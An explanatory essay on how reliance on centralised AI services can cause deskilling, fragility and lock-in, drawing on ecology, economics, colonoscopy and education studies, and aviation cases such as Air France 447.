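# Dependence on centralised AI systems: fragility, lock-in and reversibility

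## The argument and its terms

*Dependence* on a system means relying on it for a function that one could not soon perform acceptably without it. A *centralised system* serves many users while one party controls its operation, or access to it, from one point, even if its machines are in many places. A chatbot that answers millions of people from a dozen data centres is centralised in this sense because its operator can switch it off for everyone at once, which nobody can do with pocket calculators.

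Concern about depending on centralised systems is much older than AI. Ecologists, economists and at least one novelist supplied most of its vocabulary, which writers on AI risk have adopted because AI models can now do work that used to be left to people, such as judging, advising and deciding. The argument has four steps: delegating a task to a central system saves effort; the local skills and arrangements previously used for the task decay; a failure or withdrawal of the system then does more harm than it would have done at the start; and leaving becomes harder, so the dependence persists even if people come to regret it.

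### One clinic, four steps

Suppose a small-town clinic has two receptionists, a paper diary, an informal arrangement to send overflow patients to a practice in the next town, and a nurse who does triage by telephone, deciding how urgently each caller needs a doctor. The clinic then subscribes to an outside service in which an AI model asks patients about their symptoms, ranks them by urgency and books their appointments. Patients no longer wait on hold, and the nurse has time to dress wounds. Hardly anyone disputes the first step of the argument, which is that such a service brings these benefits.

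The second step is decay. The nurse triages a few calls a month, then none. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through disuse. It differs from never acquiring the skill, and the difference matters for recovery. A refresher course may restore the nurse's skill, but it will do little for a colleague who joined in the third year and never triaged a call. Arrangements decay too. The diary ends up in a cupboard, and the one person who knew whom to ring in the next town retires.

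Then, one Monday, the service stops. In its first month, a stoppage would have caused a morning's inconvenience. Now nobody at the clinic knows who has an appointment, or which of forty callers has chest pain that needs urgent attention. *Fragility* means suffering disproportionate harm from a failure. The clinic has become more fragile, even if the service has become more reliable, because it gave up its *fallback*, another way of performing the function when the central system fails. The practice in the next town can't help because it subscribes to the same service. This is a *shared failure*, in which many users fail at once because they rely on the same component. A supplier's bankruptcy or a regulator's ban would have the same effect as a fault, and would last longer.

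The fourth step doesn't require a breakdown. Suppose the price doubles, or the doctors begin to suspect that the model underrates old people's complaints. The contract lets the clinic leave with thirty days' notice, but to leave, it would have to hire a triage nurse, write a new protocol, export its records in a usable form and run both methods side by side for some months. It renews instead, and a year later leaving would take more money and work. *Reversibility* is how fully and how quickly people can restore an earlier way of doing things, or an equivalent, and how much money and work that takes. *Practical reversibility* means being able to manage that expense and work, not just having the right or the switch to go back. The clinic has little practical reversibility, even though it has the right to leave.

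The third step does not imply that the clinic is worse off on average. If the old telephone desk broke down on twenty days a year with a harm of 1 each time, and the new service fails on one day a year with a harm of 10, the clinic has halved its yearly harm but become more fragile. The change may well be a good one. It is worse if shared failure multiplies the harm, since four hundred clinics that fail on the same day cannot help each other as they could if they failed on different days. It is much worse if the outage lasts a month instead of a day.

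### Stopping and staying

The argument involves two opposite fears. One is that the system will stop and leave its users helpless. The other is that it will keep running and users will be unable to give it up. These fears call for different precautions, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

The usual remedy for stoppages is more copies, such as a second data centre that runs the same software and takes over when the first one fails. This helps patients, but the better the copies work, the less often the clinic practises without the system, and the harder it is for its manager to justify paying someone to triage by hand twice a year. Backup copies therefore reduce the first fear, of a sudden stop, but increase the second, that the system will become too disruptive to switch off. They also share a program, an operator and a contract, so a faulty update or a decision to end the service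 affects all of them together. A nurse with a paper protocol guards against both fears, but the clinic has to pay for this even in years when nothing goes wrong. Similarly, an operator's ability to shut a system down quickly partly addresses the second fear but makes a sudden stop slightly more likely for every user.

E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) combines the fears of fragility and lock-in, and is still usually cited as the origin of the worry. Its characters live alone in underground rooms where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and company, and they can no longer do much for themselves. When a man drops a book on a gangway that has no mechanism to lift it, he feels his arm to see how the muscles have failed him and leaves the book lying. Nobody understands the Machine as a whole. The authorities abolish the respirators that people believe they need to survive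 on the surface, and the public accepts this quietly because few wanted to go there. Later the music falters, the beds fail to appear, and the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. By the time the Machine stops, people have long since lost the means of leaving. Fiction is not evidence that any society would behave like this, but Forster saw early that people might give up those means while they had no wish to leave.

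The AI-risk literature calls this condition *enfeeblement*, meaning deskilling on the scale of a society, with loss of the ability to govern itself. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe it as the sum of many small delegations, each sensible on its own. Competition pushes companies and public bodies to automate hiring, lending or diagnosis, and they lose the people who used to exercise judgement on someone's behalf. Individuals may lose the ability to recognise when a recommendation is inappropriate. Grey and Segerie fear that a society could dismantle so much of what it needs to function without AI that going back becomes "practically impossible", even if the risks have become plain.

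Grey and Segerie argue this but do not measure it. How quickly skills fade, and whether they can be recovered, would have to be observed. Their remark about recognising bad recommendations does add to the four steps, because the fourth step assumes that somebody comes to regret the arrangement. In the clinic, a nurse who still triages would be best placed to notice that the model underrates old people's complaints, but the clinic no longer has such a nurse.

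### Two meanings of resilience

*Local resilience* is the ability of a person, workplace or community to keep an essential function going, or restore it, with its own means. The distinction between keeping a function going and restoring it goes back to the ecologist C. S. Holling.

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb disturbance and still persist with the same internal relationships. A system can be very resilient without being stable. Populations of the spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on Canadian fir forests, swing between extreme rarity and devastating outbreaks, so the forest community is very unstable, yet it has survived outbreaks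 for centuries. Both properties are now called resilience. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, called the speed of return "engineering resilience" and the size of shock that a system can take before it changes into something else "ecological resilience".

An AI booking service that recovers from a crash in four minutes has excellent engineering resilience. Its recovery time doesn't show whether a clinic could get through three weeks without the service, which is a question of ecological resilience.

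Holling's fisheries show how the second kind can decline unnoticed. The trout catch in Lake Michigan held at around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then collapsed, with the fish close to extinction by the 1950s. The immediate cause was probably the sea lamprey, an invading predator. Holling thought that decades of fishing had already reduced the population's capacity to absorb a shock, with no obvious sign of trouble, and that some other event would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not.

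Holling's later paper described a case closer to the problem of backup copies. Insecticide spraying in eastern Canada during the 1950s and 1960s kept the budworm down and preserved the pulp and paper industry in the short term. But the industry built more mills, and the partly protected forest grew more uniform over larger areas. Suppressing small outbreaks had left both vulnerable to a worse one than anyone had seen. Holling also came to think that such episodes need not end badly, since a crisis sometimes led the managing agencies to learn something new.

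Applying the ecological idea of resilience to clinics and computers is an analogy, and a limited one, because people can respond to a warning by hiring a nurse, while forests cannot respond in this way. The analogy has still been influential. In *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, Lindseth connects the use of resilience as a goal for critical infrastructure to Holling's 1973 article, and points to *Brittle Power*, in which Amory and L. Hunter Lovins acknowledge a debt to Holling.

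### Three scales of lock-in

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs very likely to persist for a long time, whether or not people would still choose it. It usually grows out of *path dependence*, the narrowing of later choices by earlier ones. People use the word at very different scales. The smallest is lock-in to a supplier. For example, a clinic may keep its records in one company's format and find that moving them costs too much, even though a rival could do the same job. Lock-in to a technology is wider, because changing supplier no longer helps. If every practice in the country has automated triage and the nursing schools have stopped teaching it, the clinic can switch vendors but can't go back to having nurses do triage.

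The standard account of technological lock-in is Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Increasing returns means that a technology becomes more worth adopting as more people adopt it. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), gives the example of cars arriving on an island with no rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers choose whichever side they like until one side, by chance, gets far enough ahead that everyone adopts it, even though it may not be the better side.

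In the model behind the example, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. An adopter who prefers A gets a payoff of a + r·nA from A and b + r·nB from B, where nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters, a is larger than b, and r is the gain from each additional adopter. This adopter will choose B once B's lead, nB − nA, exceeds (a − b)/r. If a − b is 2 and r is 0.1, B needs a lead of more than 20 adopters. From then on both groups choose B, and its lead can only grow. The same holds for A with the roles reversed. Between the two thresholds the lead moves at random, so it must eventually cross one of them.

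When B leads by 200 in the model, bringing one newcomer back to A would take a subsidy of more than 18 (0.1 × 200 − 2), nine times the original difference in taste. This is why Arthur doubted that standard taxes and subsidies could easily undo such an outcome. His assumptions only partly fit AI services. In the 1983 version, nobody owns the technologies or sets their price, whereas the owner of an AI service can charge low prices to gain an early lead and raise them later.

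The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of lock-in, though economists have argued for decades over whether it is a real one. According to David (1985), *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, its inventor arranged the keys to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals that avoided jamming were appearing, yet the industry settled on QWERTY in the 1890s. David attributed this to touch typing, which had used the QWERTY layout since it began in the late 1880s. Typists learned the layout that employers owned, and employers bought machines that typists already knew how to use. Manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive. David argued that the market had standardised on the wrong system, citing US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain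 from the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan later tested whether participants in a laboratory market would stay with an inferior product. They found no case of it, according to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog history of the keyboard that sides with the sceptics.

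On the evidence, QWERTY is a poor example of a market stuck with a bad standard. The argument about dependence doesn't need the example, because it requires only that leaving gets harder over time, not that the clinic chose badly in the first place. The sceptics' point still matters, because it shows that persistence alone doesn't prove lock-in. A clinic that renews its contract every year may be trapped or content, and the only way to tell is to look at how hard it would be to leave. David's account of retraining also survives the dispute, but it applies differently here. Typists stayed with QWERTY because they already knew how to use it, while the clinic stays with its supplier because it has lost the skill to do without it.

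The third scale is the course of a whole civilisation, meaning its institutions, distribution of power and values. Grey and Segerie worry that widely used AI systems could entrench a society's present moral views, including errors nobody has noticed yet, and they ask the reader to imagine such systems trained on the attitudes of the 1960s. Other writers argue that AI-run institutions could keep a society on one course for far longer than any human regime has. Evidence from keyboards is of little use at this scale, because there may be no outside competitor to switch to.

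### The case for letting skills go

One objection is that the four steps describe ordinary progress and make it sound alarming. People have always dropped skills that tools replaced, usually to their benefit. Few people can now light a fire without a match, shoe a horse or extract a square root by hand, but hardly anyone suffers for it, and the time saved went into other skills. Keeping every replaced skill in practice would take far too much time and money. People also remember the old methods as better than they were, since a tired nurse at the end of a shift also misses chest pains.

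Holling looked for exceptions to his own rule that tight control creates vulnerability, and considered warm-blooded animals. They keep their body temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal limit and use ten times as much energy on metabolism as cold-blooded animals do. They tolerate a range of only about 20 degrees of internal temperature, compared with about 40 for cold-blooded animals on land. By his measure they have lost resilience, yet birds and mammals have flourished. This suggests that a narrow tolerance can be well worth accepting as long as the regulator is dependable.

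But every mammal has its own temperature regulator, and when one animal's fails, the rest of the herd stays warm. Matches and calculators also fail one at a time, a neighbour usually has another, and no distant owner can withdraw them all. The counter-claim is therefore most convincing for tools that people hold separately and for tasks that can wait. It is weaker where one operator serves everyone, where the function is urgent, where no specialists maintain the old skill, or where people need that skill to check the tool's work. A central triage service may meet all four conditions, while an AI model that drafts a clinic's newsletter meets perhaps one.

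The two sides disagree mostly about facts, and those facts vary by function. AI services are young, and few users have had to do without one for long, so part of the evidence has to come from older automation. That evidence applies to AI only to the extent that the skill, the urgency and the degree of central control are similar. Three questions need answering in every case: what people lost when they handed the task over, what fallback remained when the system failed or was withdrawn, and how much time, money and effort it took to go back to working without it.

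## Endoscopists in Poland: skill measured before and after AI assistance

Scholars warned that AI could erode doctors' skills well before anyone measured the effect. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) listed deskilling among the risks, along with the danger that single points of failure would make health care more fragile. The first figures from everyday practice came six years later, from four colonoscopy clinics in Poland. They concern only the second step of the argument, the decay of a skill that a machine has partly taken over. No AI system failed or was withdrawn at these clinics.

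In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of this skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of an endoscopist's colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI detection systems analyse the live video and mark anything that looks like a polyp. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, they raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

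*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before clinics installed an AI system with those done without it in the three months after. The clinics, in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski, were taking part in a larger trial of AI in cancer screening. Each installed the same Olympus system between 25 November and 14 December 2021, and from then on it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after installation, while staff were getting used to the system, and counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, not screening ones.

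The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%).

### Six points, or a fifth

The endoscopists found adenomas in six fewer patients per 100, an absolute fall of 6.0 percentage points. The relative fall is about 21% (6.0 divided by 28.4). Both figures are correct, but the relative one sounds much worse. Neither is precise, because the 95% confidence interval for the absolute fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, which is a relative fall of about 6% to 37%.

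The relative figure is more informative about skill. A detection rate is the product of *p*, the share of patients who have an adenoma, and *s*, the share of those patients in whom the endoscopist finds one. If *p* stayed the same, *s* fell by 21%, whatever the value of *p*. For example, if half of the patients had adenomas, the endoscopists found them in 57% of those patients before the AI arrived and in 45% afterwards.

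But the results would be the same if the endoscopists' skill had not changed, so that they still found adenomas in 57% of the patients who had them, and only 39% of the later patients had adenomas. The conclusion that AI weakened the doctors' skill therefore depends on the two groups of patients being alike.

### Was it the AI?

The later patients were younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men (45% instead of 38%), which should raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded. Their model divided patients into two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

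Poland caused a larger disturbance on 1 January 2022 by suspending its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics filled the free places from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients who would otherwise still have been waiting may have had milder complaints and fewer adenomas. The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because a hurried inspection finds less. She also finds it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all of the later unassisted patients.

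In the later period, the endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 colonoscopies done with AI, or 25.3%. An earlier randomised trial had found that this system raises detection by about a fifth. If the patients were similar and the endoscopists' skill had not declined, the assisted rate should have been near 34%, but it was lower than the unassisted rate had been in the autumn. A change in the patients would explain why both the assisted and unassisted rates were low in the later period. Deskilling could also explain both, but only if the endoscopists had become less thorough even with the AI switched on.

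Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their control groups had already lost some skill by using it on other days. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether those doctors had used AI at all. A newer American study, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), weakens the suggestion further. It covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, where detection rose significantly with AI. The comparison group was endoscopists at 97 other facilities, so doctors alternating between assisted and unassisted work can't easily account for the gain.

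The decline was also uneven. Detection fell at all four clinics, and only four endoscopists improved. But the five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. On these numbers, the women account for about two-thirds of the decline. Rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had started highest, as one would expect if those clinics' autumn rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Advanced adenomas matter more for the patient, but they are so rare that a study of this size could easily miss a change.

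According to Healthcare in Europe (2025), a comment in the same journal called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori were more cautious about their study. Replying to critics in the journal's correspondence pages, they described it as hypothesis-generating and said that trials still had to determine whether the effect is real.

In a critical letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but preferred the term "skill reallocation" to "deskilling". An endoscopist who can rely on the AI to flag polyps may spend less attention on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel, or on judging which growths matter. They compare this to using a calculator and don't consider it harmful in itself, but think it becomes unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the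 abilities that staff need when the AI is absent or wrong. Endoscopists might be reallocating their skills in this way, but that helps only if they get better at the other tasks, which nobody measured. Even then, patients examined without AI would still be affected by the loss of skill at spotting polyps.

There is a plausible mechanism for a loss of skill. In a laboratory study that both sides cite, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when a detection system was running, as if they were waiting for its markers. The Polish figures are reasonable grounds for suspecting such a loss, but they are weak evidence that it was exactly 21%, because the patients, the season and the clinics' caseload changed along with the AI.

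### Does the skill come back?

Budzyń and colleagues stopped collecting data on 9 March 2022, while the AI was still in use, and never tested the endoscopists after a period without it. Their study therefore provides no information about whether the endoscopists' skills would recover.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which doesn't require a laboratory report.

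| Unadjusted detection rate | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced group, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, did better while they had the AI. After the researchers adjusted for which endoscopist did each examination, that group's final rate was almost the same as its first. Neither group showed a significant loss.

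Pedersen and colleagues, who include Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, offer a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss of skill may therefore disappear once endoscopists stop using AI.

The Norwegian trial can't confirm this hopeful reading. Nobody measured how the endoscopists performed without AI during the months when they were using it, and a loss followed by a full recovery would leave the same figures as no loss at all. The experienced endoscopists also gained nothing from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some disliked it and made little use of it. If so, there was little reason for their skill to fade. The estimate is also imprecise. For the experienced group, it is compatible with a final rate of about 23%,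 a fall of five points.

A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with a temporary loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so assisted and unassisted examinations took place during the same period, much as in Poland. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who had started with high detection rates maintained them. If using AI on some days makes endoscopists worse at detection without it on others, the effect should have appeared here too. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss.

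One study found a decline and two did not, and none supplies the evidence the others lack. A modest loss while AI is in use remains possible, but there is no good evidence yet of a lasting one. To measure how long recovery takes, researchers would have to test the same endoscopists without AI before, during and at several points after a period of using it, alongside colleagues who never used it. Researchers can assume a recovery curve in a mathematical model, but no colonoscopy data yet establish its shape. AI researchers have not filled this gap. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling.

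### Skills that people never learn

The Polish endoscopists had all trained long before the AI arrived. Someone who starts training now may never practise without it, and before-and-after studies are poorly suited to measuring the effect of that, because they detect lost skill by comparing people with their earlier selves. A trainee has no earlier skill to lose and will usually get better with time, even if they would have improved more without AI. The only way to see the shortfall is to compare them with similar learners who had no AI. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists illustrate this. Their last-phase examinations came on average 17 months after their first-phase ones, but their detection rate, adjusted for who did each examination, had barely changed. They may have already reached their ceiling, or they might have improved without the AI, and the trial had no group that could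 show which.

Experiments outside medicine have such a group. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports an experiment in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, over four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and some without AI. All then took a test on the same material without help.

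According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with ordinary chat access solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, then scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems but did about as well on the test as those who had worked alone. The hints prevented the harm but did not improve what students could do by themselves. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the study's paper, concluded that students had used GPT-4 as a "crutch".

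GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which could make them better tutors but also make copying from them more tempting. Newer experiments give mixed results, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. In one, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library (a package of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, a gap of 0.738 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly 77% of the engineers who worked without AI did better than the average engineer who had it. The Turkish experiment also produced a figure of 17%, but this is a coincidence, since a school test and a programming quiz have different scales.

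Screen recordings suggested that the engineers who handed the task to the assistant learned least, while those who engaged with it kept most of their learning. But the engineers chose how to use it, and people who ask for explanations may be better learners to begin with. The Turkish experiment is stronger on this point because the researchers, not the students, decided who got hints and who got answers.

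Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite overall result with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Here too, the people who used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In all these experiments, the effect on learning varied with what people asked the AI to do.

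The evidence on colonoscopy trainees is thin but fairly encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally, but there were only six of them and the study was retrospective. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in the correspondence on the Polish study, worry that trainees will learn to look for the AI's markers instead of for polyps, and so never develop the search habits of a good endoscopist. A polyp detector is also difficult to compare with a chatbot, because it marks something the trainee can then examine, which is closer to a hint than to a finished answer.

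For the next generation of staff, failing to learn a skill matters more than losing it, because experienced people retire. An endoscopist whose skill has declined can still teach others how to examine thoroughly, but someone who never had the skill can't, and needs the whole training. In one estimate that Pedersen and colleagues cite, trainees reach an adequate detection rate after 325 colonoscopies in male patients and 539 in female patients. Somebody competent has to supervise at least the early ones. A hospital that waits to rebuild the skill until its last fully trained endoscopists have left would therefore need to bring in teachers from elsewhere, and there might be few available if every hospital had trained its staff in the same way.

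### Whether anyone would notice

Radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation, is a useful comparison because it depends more on judgement than on visual detection. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of staff at a North American hospital system that had started using a commercial AI planning tool. The tool drafts a plan for delivering enough radiation to the tumour while sparing healthy organs, and staff review and adjust it. The 42 participants included 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists and 7 dosimetrists, who draw up the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud as they worked.

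At first, everything the hospital tracked improved. Planning became 15% faster, the plans were better and staff reported more confidence. After a few months, some staff voiced unease. One specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Another participant accepted suggestions without knowing why the AI had made them. Ehsan and colleagues report that clinicians' manual skills atrophied over the year. They call such changes asymptomatic because the usual performance figures don't show them.

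Unlike a detection rate, this evidence comes from what people said and how they worked, and it can't measure the loss or show how long recovery would take. The researchers also changed the situation they were studying when, in response to staff concerns, they added a feature that showed who had altered a plan and why. Still, the staff's unease is informative, since they had little to gain by admitting it and the hospital's own figures gave them no reason to.

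Self-assessment can't replace a test, though. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Turkish students who used AI erred in the other direction and were overly optimistic about their learning. So people may feel rusty or competent when they are not, and managers who see only assisted results couldn't tell whether they were right.

van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods with the AI switched off, rather as some pilots practise flying by hand. Such audits would be new for most clinics. The Polish researchers could calculate an unassisted detection rate only because a trial had turned the AI off on certain days. At a clinic that leaves it on all the time, the same decline could happen without anyone being able to see it until the first day the system was down.

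## Airline pilots: keeping manual skill alongside automation

Airline pilots have worked with autopilots for decades, whereas the Polish endoscopists had worked with AI for about three months. Regulators also test pilots regularly, and investigators study their accidents in detail. Aviation therefore offers better evidence of how long reliance on a machine affects skill, and of what an industry can do about it. But autopilots are an older kind of automation that follows fixed rules instead of learning from data. They also aren't centralised, because every aircraft carries its own and nobody can switch them all off at once. The lessons for AI are mainly about people who supervise a machine and must sometimes take over from it.

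### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of that position. It is mostly about control rooms in process industries, with some examples from the cockpit.

Her argument starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer did not know how to automate, which tends to be the rare and difficult cases. They have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But they no longer get practice from routine work, because the machine does it. When they take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than they needed on an ordinary shift.

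Bainbridge described what operators lack when they have only monitored an automated process and must take it over. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. Someone who has only watched for a year may have become a novice again, and can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsiness. Their knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also lack a feel for what the process is doing when they take over. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

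Watching the machine is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, and then somebody must notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A person also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it weighs more factors than they can, and does so faster. If a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the human should overrule it. This problem is worse with AI models, because they don't follow rules that a supervisor could look up.

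Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later recruits would never acquire those skills. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise. She reasoned from earlier experiments and her knowledge of industrial plants, and did not measure any loss of skill herself.

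### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air-accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). At around 2:02 a.m. Universal Time, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The co-pilot at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, and the co-pilot monitoring him was 37 and had 6,547.

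At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the computers were receiving conflicting speeds. The automatic throttle also disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The aircraft itself was flying normally. Safety planners expected the crew to keep it steady, recognise that the speed readings were wrong and, if necessary, set the nose angle and thrust given in a written procedure.

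The co-pilot at the controls instead moved his sidestick sharply from side to side and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed. His colleague noticed that they had lost the speed readings and told him several times to descend, but neither man called for the procedure. The computers had detected the speed problem, but the screen that lists failures showed one message after another, none of them about the speed readings.

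At 2:10:51 a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. The one at the controls applied full thrust and kept raising the nose, although the only way to recover was to lower it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at some 10,000 feet a minute. He did not recognise the stall either. BEA thought a diagnosis would have been very difficult for someone who had not seen how the situation began, an example of the missing feel for the process that Bainbridge had described. The original fault had lasted about a minute at most, but the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

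The stall warning's design made things worse. It stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it went silent when the stall was deepest and started again when the co-pilot lowered the nose. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped.

BEA's list of factors behind the accident included the absence of any training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in using the unreliable-airspeed procedure there. People often cite the accident as proof that autopilots make pilots forget how to fly, but BEA did not go that far, and the co-pilots could not have forgotten high-altitude skills they had never been taught. They had encountered stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with the warning expected.

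BEA came closest to claiming deskilling when it wrote that training practices limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills". It also cited an internal Air France review, which had found that some long-haul pilots, and some pilots the airline had trained from scratch, flew poorly. But BEA had no earlier test of the two co-pilots' flying to compare with their performance that night, and it gave at least as much weight to shock, confusing displays and poor coordination. Other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had also failed to apply the procedure and doubted the stall warning, yet they had stayed close to their flight path. The accident therefore fits Bainbridge's argument well, because it was a rare, hard case that nobody had practised for, but it is weak evidence that the co-pilots had once flown better.

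### Hands and heads in the simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator to find out which skills fade. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours. They flew set routes with the autopilot on, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and then by hand without it. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went fully off the scale of the course indicator.

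| Errors while arriving at the airport | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

The differences in the table were not statistically significant, and Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots had kept their hand control reasonably well, even though only two of the 16 ever switched off both the autopilot and the flight director to stay in practice. Hand control was worse when pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, which is a busy phase. They missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two manual conditions and in 2 of 32 in the other.

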